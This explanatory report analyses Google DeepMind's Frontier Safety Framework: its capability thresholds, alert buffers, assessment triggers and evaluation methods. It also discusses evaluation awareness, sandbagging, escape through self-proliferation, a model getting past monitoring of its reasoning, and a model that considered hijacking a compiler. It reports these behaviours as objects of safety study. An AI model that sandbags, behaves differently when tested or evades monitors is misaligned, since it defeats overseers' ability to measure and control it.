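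Since version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold only if it provides enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on facts that no test of the model can measure, such as how many attacks criminals attempt. Suppose, as in the earlier example of uplift, that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 10%, and that each success costs society $500 million. If criminals make 40 attempts a year, the additional expected harm is 40 × 0.08 × $500 million, or $1.6 billion. If they make 5 attempts, it is $200 million. The test result is the same in both cases, so whether the model reaches the threshold depends on a guess about the number of attempts and on where "severe" begins, which Google doesn't say.

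One argument for the new wording is that cost is an imperfect measure of harm. A tenfold saving may matter little if defenders improve just as fast, and a threefold saving could matter a great deal if it made attacks affordable for thousands of new attackers. Fixed comparisons also go out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body that Google helped found, calls clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk "inherently difficult" to set, because new flaws keep appearing while developers fix old ones.

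Google also changed the baseline from the AI tools of 2024 to a world without generative AI. This makes the CCL easier to reach, since help that the 2024 tools already gave now counts as uplift. Together, the changes make it hard to tell whether the CCL is now harder or easier to reach overall.

In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, written under version 3.0, Google DeepMind still uses cyber risk modelling to assess how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. The framework no longer specifies a multiple for that reduction, though the assessors may still use one.

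Version 3.0 also dropped the separate CCL for cheap or automated attacks on organisations with weak defences. A wave of such attacks on small clinics, for example, would now count only if the expected harm was severe, and Google has set no cyber TCL that would cover it at a lower level.

### The research threshold: from a forecast to a record

Google DeepMind has removed the number, the dates and the forward-looking wording from its AI research threshold. In version 1.0, a model met the threshold if it "could" significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, a model met it if it could accelerate AI development or had already done so, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Since version 3.0, a model meets it only if it has already been used to speed up AI development and progress is accelerating substantially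 from "historical rates".

The figures were only examples, but a reader could ask whether the rate of progress had doubled from its 2020–2024 level and expect something close to a yes or no. "Historical rates" specifies no dates, so the choice of baseline years can decide the answer. If AI tools make progress 30% faster each year, after three years it will be about 2.2 times as fast (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), which passes the example in version 2.0. But it will be only 30% faster than the year before, so an assessor who used recent years as the baseline could conclude every year that progress had not sped up substantially.

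The change of tense affects when a model can meet the threshold. Under the first version, testers could judge a new model capable of accelerating research before anyone relied on it. Under the present wording, Google's recommendation of level 3 security applies only after the acceleration has happened, although an alert threshold is meant to give earlier warning. An advantage of the new wording is that Google can observe its own research, and a record of what happened is better evidence than a forecast from test tasks.

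Google DeepMind's Argon safety report lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as a finding of its "holistic assessment". The framework contains no number to compare this with.

### The missing sentence about stopping work

Under version 1.0, if a model reached its warning level before the right mitigations were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. This was meant to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. Version 2.0 softened this to a response plan that "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until Google could apply adequate mitigations.

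In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google replaced that sentence with conditions for accepting a risk, which concern the deployment mitigations and the security of the weights. Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "if, for example", so they were illustrations more than requirements. Google removed "for example" in version 3.1.

The requirements for release are at least as strict as before. A governance body must accept the remaining risk before any external release of a model that has reached a misuse threshold, whereas version 2.0 required approval only before general availability.

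The policy is less clear about development. Google accepts the risk of developing a model further if it judges the security adequate, so inadequate security ought to mean a pause, but Google doesn't say so. Development can continue before deployment mitigations are ready. At Seoul, Google had agreed that in the extreme case it would not develop a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. Oddly, its own policy no longer describes that case.

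At the same time, Google did remove version 2.0's warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It still says that some mitigations will protect society only if the whole industry applies them.

### What critics made of the text

When version 1.0 came out, some critics in the AI safety community called it weak. They thought the domains were well chosen and the testing plans reasonable, but they wanted commitments rather than plans. Google DeepMind listed CCLs and security levels but didn't say which level applied to which CCL, so reaching a threshold had no fixed consequence. Most of the thresholds also seemed very high to the critics, though they accepted that nobody could call a threshold too high without knowing what protections would apply below it. They couldn't tell whether the framework covered models used only inside the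 company, and they found no promise to publish results or submit to outside checks.

Google has since dealt with several of these points. In version 2.0, it matched each misuse CCL with a security level and required a safety case for each. Google DeepMind's reason was that "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process". Version 3.0 extended the safety cases to large-scale internal deployments of models that reached a research CCL. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which makes more sense because a small internal deployment can be dangerous too.

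The complaint about outside checks came up again in 2026, when a member of GovAI's team reviewed the new edition in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer considered it a meaningful improvement, mainly because the TCLs make Google act before a risk becomes severe and because Security Level 2+ addresses the threat from insiders seriously. But Google says only that it will involve outside experts "as needed", not when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The reviewer also found the new section on governance thin. The post gives its author's own opinion, and GovAI is a fairly friendly critic, given its ties to Dafoe.

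The reviewer also objected that Google doesn't explain how to tell significant from severe CBRN harm in practice, and that it's unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the stealth TCL. The reviewer thought this TCL was arguably the most important one to get right. Google had used almost the same definition of it since February 2025 and had revised the framework twice without making that definition more precise.

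Google's stated reason for the TCLs was, in the words of Flynn and colleagues, to spot and evaluate "less extreme risks sooner". Google also concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. That is a fair reason not to claim precision, but a weaker one for leaving out examples and provisional figures, which Google could correct at the review it promises at least once a year.

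In its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, Google said that it could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was "approaching" the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the stealth TCL. Such wording leaves unclear whether the model has crossed any of these thresholds. Mowshowitz called the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". He sees an industry trend towards holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement. He thinks this works if the company has a strong safety culture and keeps to the spirit of its rules, but fails utterly if those in charge only want to appear safe. He has found the practical decisions of the three leading laboratories reasonable so far, but complains that none of them is willing to commit to anything.

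## What triggers an assessment and what sets off an alert

Google does not run its full set of dangerous-capability tests on every version of Gemini, so it has to decide which versions to test fully. It also has to decide how early staff need a warning in order to act on it, because a capability threshold is of little use if the tests come too late.

### From a new model to a verdict

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), staff first identify risks. They consider what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it will have, then ask which of the resulting risks could be significant or severe. They have written specific scenarios of harm for each of the four domains.

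Staff then carry out the critical capability assessment, using early warning evaluations they build from those scenarios. It is due before a new frontier model's first external release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the label "cannot rule out being at the CCL" for a model when the evidence leaves that possibility open. Staff allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests and threat models. They apply mitigations to match the label, so a model can get the protections meant for a CCL without being shown to have reached it.

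Many releases update an existing model. For these, staff first carry out a material capability change assessment, typically at the end of a post-training run. They look at the version's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may add shortened early warning evaluations. Google requires a new critical capability assessment only if the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the change could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

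Suppose Google accepted a model's cyber risk because the model lost track of what it was doing during attacks with many steps. An update that makes the model much better at translating Welsh meets the first condition but not the second. An update that lets it keep track of a two-day programming job meets both, because the original reason for accepting the risk may no longer hold.

The second condition, that the original justification may no longer hold, is new. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), new abilities or a material improvement were enough to require another assessment, and the possible loss of that justification was the reason for the rule, not a separate condition. The change saves work on harmless updates, but staff must now predict part of an assessment's result before deciding whether to run it. Google's example of a qualifying improvement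 is a version that reaches a CCL its predecessor hadn't reached, and the full assessment is the main way to find out whether a version has done so.

General benchmarks can also miss a narrow gain. If engineers train a version on a lot of security code, its average score may hardly change even though it gets much better at breaking into networks. The shortened dangerous-capability tests would probably catch this, but Google says only that it "may" run them. Outsiders can also make an unchanged model more capable by building better software around it, and no training run at Google would prompt a check. Google tries to anticipate this by giving models tools and extra computing time in its evaluations.

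Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google built on Gemini 3 Pro and found much stronger at reasoning, is an example of an update that received a full evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation focused on Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer.

The same kind of check decides whether test results from an unfinished model still hold for the finished one. Google DeepMind ran its full set of CBRN evaluations for Gemini 3 Pro on a similar earlier version, and outside testers also worked on an earlier version. Google found no material capability change in the final version, so it kept the results after running a limited set of extra CBRN tests as a precaution. If the check missed an increase in capability, the earlier results would understate what the final model can do.

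### How far below a CCL the alert must sit

Alert thresholds exist because models keep improving between assessments. Google DeepMind calls the gap between the alert and the CCL a "safety buffer". If a model is below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL. For this to be true, the gap must be at least as large as the improvement Google expects in the meantime:

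highest safe alert = score at the CCL − (improvement per month × months to the next assessment)

In an invented example, a CCL corresponds to 80% on a test suite, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the next assessment is four months away. Models could gain 20 points by then, so the alert threshold must be 60% or lower. A model that scores 59% today would not set off the alert, and its successor should score about 79% at the next assessment, just below the CCL.

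If progress doubled to 10 points a month and the alert stayed at 60%, scores would rise from 59% to above 80% in little more than two months. Google could have a model above the CCL for nearly two months without knowing it, and by the next assessment the score would be 99%. To restore the buffer, Google could lower the alert to 40%, or keep it at 60% and test every two months.

| Improvement per month | Months between assessments | Highest safe alert |
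|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 60% |
| 10 points | 4 | 40% |
| 10 points | 2 | 60% |
| 5 points | 2 | 70% |

Under version 3.1, Google may test more often or adjust the alert if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is too small.

Real figures are much harder to get because Google defines its misuse CCLs by expected harm, so experts have to judge which test score, if any, corresponds to a given CCL. Google may also base an alert on expert opinion and other evidence. For the AI research CCLs, version 3.0 allowed Google to define an alert by its own record of speeding up research.

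Scores can also jump. In February 2026, three months after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no other model had solved consistently. An average monthly rate would have given little warning of that. Shah's case for relying on a margin depends on fairly smooth progress, so a cautious team would plan for the largest plausible jump rather than the average one, and would allow for errors in the tests. In the illustration, another 5 points for error would lower the alert to 55%.

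According to the glossary of version 3.1, Google sets its alerts "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, which is hard to reconcile with a wide buffer. A marginal gap is enough only if progress is slow or assessments are frequent, and Google doesn't say in the framework how often it runs assessments. It also doesn't always publish its alert thresholds. According to the model card, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an average of 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, where 1 matches a human-written solution. Google reports that this is below the alert threshold but doesn't say what the threshold is.

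Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so TCLs have none. This matters most for stealth. When the stealth level was still a CCL, Google checked Gemini 3.1 Pro against an alert threshold for it. Now that it is a TCL, Google still promises early warning evaluations, but no longer promises an alert before a model reaches that level.

A TCL can't fully replace an alert. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that an alert indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL, whereas a TCL marks an ability that matters in its own right.

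### What Google does after an alert

When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to the CCL, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, with help from internal and outside experts if they need it. Most plans focus on mitigations, which Google wants to have ready when a later model reaches the CCL. Google can still release the model in the meantime, because it accepts the risk of any model that hasn't reached a CCL or TCL. It released Gemini 3 Pro after the model had set off the cyber alert.

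Google sets no deadline for a response plan. In the illustration, if a model scores exactly 60%, the company has four months before a successor may reach the CCL, so safeguards that take six months to build would come too late. The alert also stops being useful as an early warning once models are above it, and staff then need other ways to tell how close the models are to the CCL. Google ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro for this reason.

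In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also allows a response plan to move the alert threshold if the risks remain acceptable and the model's abilities are still distant from the CCL. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) instead suggested adding further capability assessments for a model "quite distant" from a CCL, and version 3.0 kept that suggestion.

Raising an alert threshold is justified if there is a reason other than a model having crossed it. In the illustration, Google could raise the threshold from 60% to 70% if it began testing every two months instead of every four. It could also raise the threshold if more realistic tests showed that a model at 80% still can't do what the CCL describes, and that 90% would be a better equivalent. Either way, the buffer would still cover the expected improvement, and anyone with the figures could check the calculation.

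The alert is meant to warn staff about later models, so they defeat its purpose if they raise the threshold mainly because a model set it off. Suppose a model scores 62% and sets off the alert. Staff judge, perhaps correctly, that the model is far from dangerous and raise the threshold to 70%, but they don't test more often or learn anything new about the CCL. The next model scores 69% and doesn't set off the alert, and its successor could reach 89% before the next assessment.

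Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed Google's CBRN alert threshold, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not, under an updated framework that Google DeepMind described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google had also rewritten the CCL, so recalibrating the alert was reasonable, and it kept its CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution. But outside readers can't tell from that explanation how much of the change came from the model and how much from the new calibration.

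### From fixed intervals to judgement

In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, rather than at each release. Effective compute is a single measure of a model's performance that combines its size, training data, the computing power used and algorithmic improvements. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

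These intervals also determined the buffer. Google DeepMind wanted its tests to trigger an alert before a model came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. For example, if a model would reach a CCL at 60 units of effective compute, the alert had to come by 10 units.

Version 2.0 replaced the intervals with a plan to test the most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be far more capable than earlier ones. Version 3.1 requires a full assessment when a model is first released externally or when an update is judged to have changed it enough. Google may still keep a schedule internally. In February 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that it evaluated models "at a fixed cadence" as well as after a significant jump in capability. Version 3.1 doesn't mention a fixed cadence, although its definition of an alert threshold still refers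 to the next "assessment cycle".

Testing only at fixed intervals has drawbacks. A new training method could produce a dangerous jump two weeks after a scheduled test, while another scheduled test might go to an update that changed almost nothing. Effective compute is also an estimate. But a missed date is easier to notice than a poor judgement. Employees could point out that Google had skipped a three-month test, whereas anyone who disputes its decision that an improvement isn't material has to argue over the meaning of "material" with the people who hold the data. The model card's combination of regular tests and extra ones after a jump would address both problems if Google wrote it into the framework and published the interval.

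### Trusted testers and use inside Google

Google may skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, meaning a small, private release to particular groups or organisations. The condition, given in a footnote, is that the appropriate governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable "even if the model has reached a T/CCL", with a safety case if it has reached a CCL. On the natural reading, reviewers must assume that a model nobody has fully tested has reached a T/CCL, and then judge whether a few known users could do serious harm with it.

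Some exemption of this kind is hard to avoid, because outside testers contribute to the assessment and need the model before the assessment is finished. Ten researchers known to Google also pose a much smaller risk than millions of strangers. But Google doesn't say how many testers count as a small number, what makes them trusted, or how long such a release can last, so a private preview could grow from ten users to a thousand with no clear point at which the exemption ends.

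Gemini 4 Argon's limited release to cyber defenders might raise this question. Google restricted access because of the model's advanced cyber abilities, The Indian Express reported. Google's post on the model's safety, Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, is dated 13 October, the day of the general release. That date doesn't show whether Google used the exemption, since it may have finished the assessment before the first users got access. But a small release may still be risky if users were given access because the model is unusually good at something dangerous.

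The rules for use inside Google are looser. The full assessment is due before a model's first external release, so employees may use the model before the assessment is finished. Google requires no extra deployment mitigations against misuse inside the company because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with, say, an employee who wants help with a cyber attack. But if a model has reached the stealth TCL or one of the AI research CCLs, a governance function must accept the remaining risk before employees use it for high-risk work.

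This stricter rule applies only to a model that has reached one of those levels, yet Google doesn't require the assessment that would show this until an external release. Google could use a model to speed up its research for months before then. The company says it runs its risk process on various versions during development "as appropriate", so it may assess such models earlier in practice. The periodic reviews it promises for models at the stealth TCL can also lead to extra safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, but only once Google knows that the model has reached that level. Under the intervals in version 1.0, a test would have come due as the model's training progressed, whether or not Google planned to release it.

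## How the team's evaluation methods were developed

Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations grew out of research its staff published a year before the first Frontier Safety Framework. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and inclinations, and use the results to decide how to train, release and protect them. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Others worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, which may help explain why the companies' later frameworks have so much in common.

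### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The 2023 paper distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model is able to cause harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it tends to use its abilities for harm, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Misuse requires only that the model has the ability, because the person misusing it supplies the intent, but harm from a misaligned model requires both the ability and the tendency to use it.

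Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber attacks, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, obtaining weapons, long-range planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes a model's knowledge of what it is and its ability to tell a test from real use. A model capable of self-proliferation could escape its developers' control and pay for computers to run other AI systems.

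Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Google's CCLs follow similar reasoning, but Shevlane and colleagues said roughly how much harm they meant, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

They expected the most dangerous cases to combine several abilities, and pointed out that a user could sometimes supply one that the model lacked. A model that fails a planning test may therefore still be dangerous when used by someone who plans well.

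The paper proposes that developers study weaker models before a large training run, test the new model at regular intervals during the run, and delay or pause it if the results are bad enough. It recommends fixing the cause of any problem found instead of making superficial changes that improve the scores. It also suggests an internal testing group that is independent of the model's builders and reports directly to the company's leaders. Google's assessors instead answer to Dragan, who also co-leads post-training.

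Google developed the capability tests much sooner than the alignment tests. Shah and Farquhar say that alignment evaluation projects are usually either important or feasible, but not both. Automated audits are feasible, though it's unclear whether they matter for existential risk. A test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important, but seems very hard to build. Mowshowitz says an alignment assessment was among the new parts of the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, which came out more than three years after the 2023 paper.

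### The first tests on Gemini

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) turned the proposal into tests in four areas and applied them to Gemini 1.0, including Pro and the larger Ultra. Google has since replaced or extended much of this work.

| Area | What the testers did in 2024 | What Google did later |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception | Had the models talk one-to-one with human participants | Ran a larger study that compared a chatbot with printed-style arguments |
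| Cyber attacks | Gave the models a command line and set them hacking challenges | Wrote harder challenges and retired several older tests |
| Self-proliferation | Set agents tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves | Dropped the autonomy CCL in 2025 |
| Self-reasoning | Tested whether agents could reason about and change their own set-up | Wrote 11 tests of situational awareness and separate tests of stealth |

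The persuasion studies used four kinds of conversation, which Google later repeated with Gemma 2, a family of smaller models that anyone can download. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes recruiting participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. In "Charm Offensive", participants said whether the model had human traits such as being funny. In "Hidden Agenda", the model tried to get them to do something for a reason it concealed. Of those who talked to the largest Gemma 2 model, 34% clicked a link, 9% looked up information and 11% ran code. "Money Talks" measured how much the model could persuade people to give to charity, and "Web of Lies" tested whether it could change their beliefs about questions with right and wrong answers. Gemma 2 was significantly worse than a human at persuading people of wrong answers.

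Charm Offensive and Web of Lies each had 100 participants, which is enough to detect only large effects. If a model persuades 30 of 100 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%. Two models tested on 100 people each would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Google's later manipulation study of Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants.

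Google also tested Gemini 1.0 for weapons risks, which the four areas did not include. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, human raters judged answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google also scored answers to more than 360 questions on chemical hazards. The same report says the agents were not close to succeeding on most of the self-proliferation tasks.

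Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the tests of the next generation, Gemini 1.5, were enough to "rule out extreme risk with high confidence". That conclusion was reasonable for models that failed most of the hard tasks, but it provides little evidence about current ones. Two years later, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching three of its thresholds.

The first framework gave the tests a formal role. Mary Phuong said in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that Google had committed to putting mitigations in place once a test gave an early warning. Shah and colleagues described the policy more cautiously, agreeing with critics that the framework contained no commitments, because the science was at an early stage. They said they ultimately cared about whether the work was done.

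### Estimating a success rate close to zero

Phuong and colleagues needed a way to measure abilities their models almost never showed. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, testers need an average of 10,000 runs to see one success. A run can take hours, so this is rarely practical. Yet a rate this low could matter if an attacker could afford to run the agent thousands of times.

Their solution was to divide long tasks into milestones. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. Testers start the agent at each milestone in turn, using a human's solution for all the steps before it, and record how often it succeeds. They then multiply the results:

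chance of completing the task = chance of passing milestone 1 × chance of passing milestone 2 after milestone 1 × … × chance of passing the last milestone after all the others

An agent that passes each of three milestones 5% of the time should complete the task once in 8,000 attempts (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). Testers would need thousands of complete runs to measure that directly, but they can get a rough estimate from a hundred runs at each milestone.

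The method can put a low upper limit on an agent's chance of completing a task even if the agent never succeeds. The "Implement paper" task had four milestones, and both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten unaided runs at each one. Phuong and colleagues first treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at each milestone, then updated this assumption using the failures. They concluded, with 97.5% probability, that the chance of completing the task in one try was below 1 in 2,700. By the same reasoning, 40 failed runs of the whole task would have shown only that the chance was below about 1 in 12.

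An attacker can keep trying, however. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 40 failures to find how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the number is 169, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the number is only 10.

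The difference arises because an agent that loses its progress must pass four milestones in a row. If the agent had an 8.8% chance at each milestone, forty failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time, because (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025. At that rate, it would pass all four in a row about once in 16,600 tries. The limit of 1 in 2,700 comes from a different statistical method, so the two figures aren't comparable. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and 11 attempts are enough to give it a more than 1% chance of getting them.

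A real agent would often keep some of its progress, since files stay on a disk and accounts stay open after a later step fails, so the lower figure may be more realistic for many tasks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also warn that their calculation assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the goal and that attempts don't fail for a shared reason. If an agent failed all 40 runs because it lacked one tool, giving it that tool could make the earlier failures irrelevant.

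### Why the estimates tend to be too low

If an agent couldn't get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. At each step the model produced several possible next actions, which the testers ranked by the probability the model assigned them. A human expert then chose the first action on the list that was likely to make progress. Choosing the action in position *i* counted as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help. This corresponds to a probability of 1/2 for the first action and 1/12 for the third, and multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the task.

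In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked both methods on tasks that models could sometimes complete. They tested the milestone method with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten tasks, mostly from a public benchmark. They ran each whole task 100 times to measure the success rate directly, and each milestone 100 times to calculate the method's prediction.

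The milestone method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in order. The measured success rate then fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one of the ten tasks. When runs were judged by the final answer alone, as an attacker would judge them, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

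The underestimate arises because milestones describe one route to a goal, but an agent may find another. In one of the original Gemini tasks, building a software product, the milestones placed signing up for an online service before installing a programming library, but an agent could have done these steps in the opposite order. Broad tasks such as repairing a large program have many more possible routes.

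The expert method did worse. Its estimates had little relation to the agents' actual success rates and were too low for every task. Højmark and colleagues traced much of the error to the formula, which gives each step at most a 1/2 chance of success, however easy it is. For a ten-step task that a model almost always completes, the formula would put the chance of success at 1 in 1,024 at most.

These errors make a model look safer than it is. The experiments used other models, so they can't show how large the errors were for Gemini 1.0. The errors probably didn't change the conclusion about Gemini 1.0, which was far from completing most of the tasks, but the same methods would be a poor basis for a close decision about a stronger model.

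Google DeepMind used a simpler method to test Gemini 3 Pro on cyber attacks. It ran each challenge 75 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This method doesn't assume the model will take a particular route, but it can miss very rare successes. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, testers have about a 53% chance of seeing a success in 75 attempts, compared with 10% in 10 attempts and 87% in 200. Google DeepMind's choice of challenges also draws on a 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues that divides cyber attacks into stages.

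### How hard the testers try

Small improvements in elicitation can greatly increase how often an agent completes long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row about 12% of the time. If better software around the model raises the rate for each step to 95%, the agent will complete all 20 about 36% of the time, although the model hasn't changed.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which Shah's team describes its overall strategy, says that elicitation should find the score a model would reach with about as much extra work as a motivated attacker would do. That work could include further training, better prompts, or more computing time for each answer. If testers do less, someone may discover a better technique after release and show that the safeguards were too weak for the model's real abilities.

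The paper also says that to find an upper limit on the risk, testers need a model without mitigations that suppress its abilities. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 questions about weapons and answers the other 20 correctly. Its 20% score doesn't show whether it could answer the 80 it refused, and an attacker who bypasses the refusals might get correct answers to all 80.

Deciding when testers should stop is harder, since they can always find some way to improve a score. They could try harder than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and not a good use of effort. It leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

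There is a good argument for putting more effort into testing than the paper seems to recommend. Google's testers have limited time before a launch, whereas attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available, and one person who finds a good technique can share it with everyone else. Although Google can retrain the model and inspect its internal activity, which its customers usually can't do, this helps only if testers use those methods.

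For Gemini 3 Pro, Google built software that made the model summarise what it had just learned and check its strategy before each action. If the model produced an invalid command, the software returned the error and let it try again, up to five times. In the cyber tests, the model could run programs and search the web. In the tests of AI research, Google used METR's existing agent software with few changes. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and Google counted the best result for most tasks.

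Google also looked for failures unrelated to the model's ability, because a crashed test can produce the same score as an incapable model. It sampled records of the tests and checked some by hand and some with Gemini's help, including automated checks for 12 kinds of failure, such as broken tools and error messages from the test environment.

Google acknowledges that better elicitation makes it harder to compare Gemini 3 Pro with older models in the cyber tests. Gemini 3 Pro had extra tools and could take more steps, which may account for part of any improvement. Google also cites larger numbers of attempts, but Gemini 3 Pro's 75 attempts at each challenge were more than the 10 to 30 for Gemini 2.0 models and fewer than the 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google accepts uneven comparisons because it considers measuring the newest model accurately more important than keeping the tests uniform. This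 priority is sensible when older models are further from the thresholds.

The Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't mention retraining the model to do better on the dangerous tasks, or testing a version without its safety training. These are important omissions by the standard of the 2025 paper, particularly for questions the released model might refuse. Google's Argon report has a section on elicitation across the frontier safety tests, with further sections for cyber attacks and manipulation.

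### When a model recognises a test

Even thorough elicitation can fail if the model behaves differently in tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes this might do badly on purpose to avoid appearing dangerous, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In an alignment test, it might instead behave better than usual.

An invented example shows how this can distort the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1.8%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 1.2%. The model will appear to have improved, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

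A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, as ASAT found when it ran alignment tests on Gemini. Shah and Farquhar explain that the models treated the exercise as a test of strategic skill, not of alignment. A bad result may therefore exaggerate the danger, and testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model behaves worse outside tests.

Google looked for test awareness and sandbagging when it tested Gemini 3 Pro. It ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain and read records by hand from the AI research and misalignment tests. In a number of these records, the model's written reasoning showed clear awareness that the environment was artificial, but Google found no sandbagging.

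Some examples show how awareness can affect a score even when the model isn't trying to hide an ability. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro had to solve arithmetic problems with a faulty calculator. The model reasoned that in "these environments" a strange tool might be there for a purpose, so it should usually follow the tool's answers. A person who wanted correct sums would have preferred it to fix the calculator. In another test, the model had a secret goal and had nearly used up its allowance of suspicious actions. It considered "sandbagging" by finishing only its ordinary tasks, but rejected the idea because the secret goal was important.

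Google also examined records from the model's post-training and found at least one example of evaluation awareness. In contradictory or impossible situations, the model's outputs sometimes expressed frustration and doubt about whether its environment was real, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". Google is monitoring this because a model that detects oversight during training may be more likely to sandbag later.

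All these searches depend largely on what the model writes down, so they can find a model that openly speculates about being in a test but may miss one that recognises the test and doesn't mention it. Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often get past monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

ASAT has responded mainly by making the tests more realistic. It developed "honeypot" evaluations, which use real situations from a model's deployment to give it an opportunity for sabotage that a well-aligned model would be unlikely to take. It also built Gram, an automated auditing system meant to produce more realistic conversations. Gram also investigates the causes of any misbehaviour. Shah and Farquhar think the honeypots might catch early attempts at scheming, but probably not a very competent schemer.

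Google's chapter on weapons risks in the Argon report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz concludes from the report that evaluation awareness is much higher in Argon than before, but that the evidence on how it affects the results is mixed. He quotes a case in which Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. Argon wrote that it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper", and so must not do it. Argon avoided the harmful action, but the reason it gave would hardly apply if it believed that no researchers were watching.

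## Cyberattack evaluations

Google uses its cyber tests to estimate how much cheaper a model would make a serious attack. The tests are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to get into a prepared computer system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The number of flags a model finds is weak evidence of danger on its own, because some challenges cover much harder work than others. A model that solves only a few could save a criminal months if those few used to require a specialist, while a model that solves dozens could save him almost no time if he could already do the work in an afternoon.

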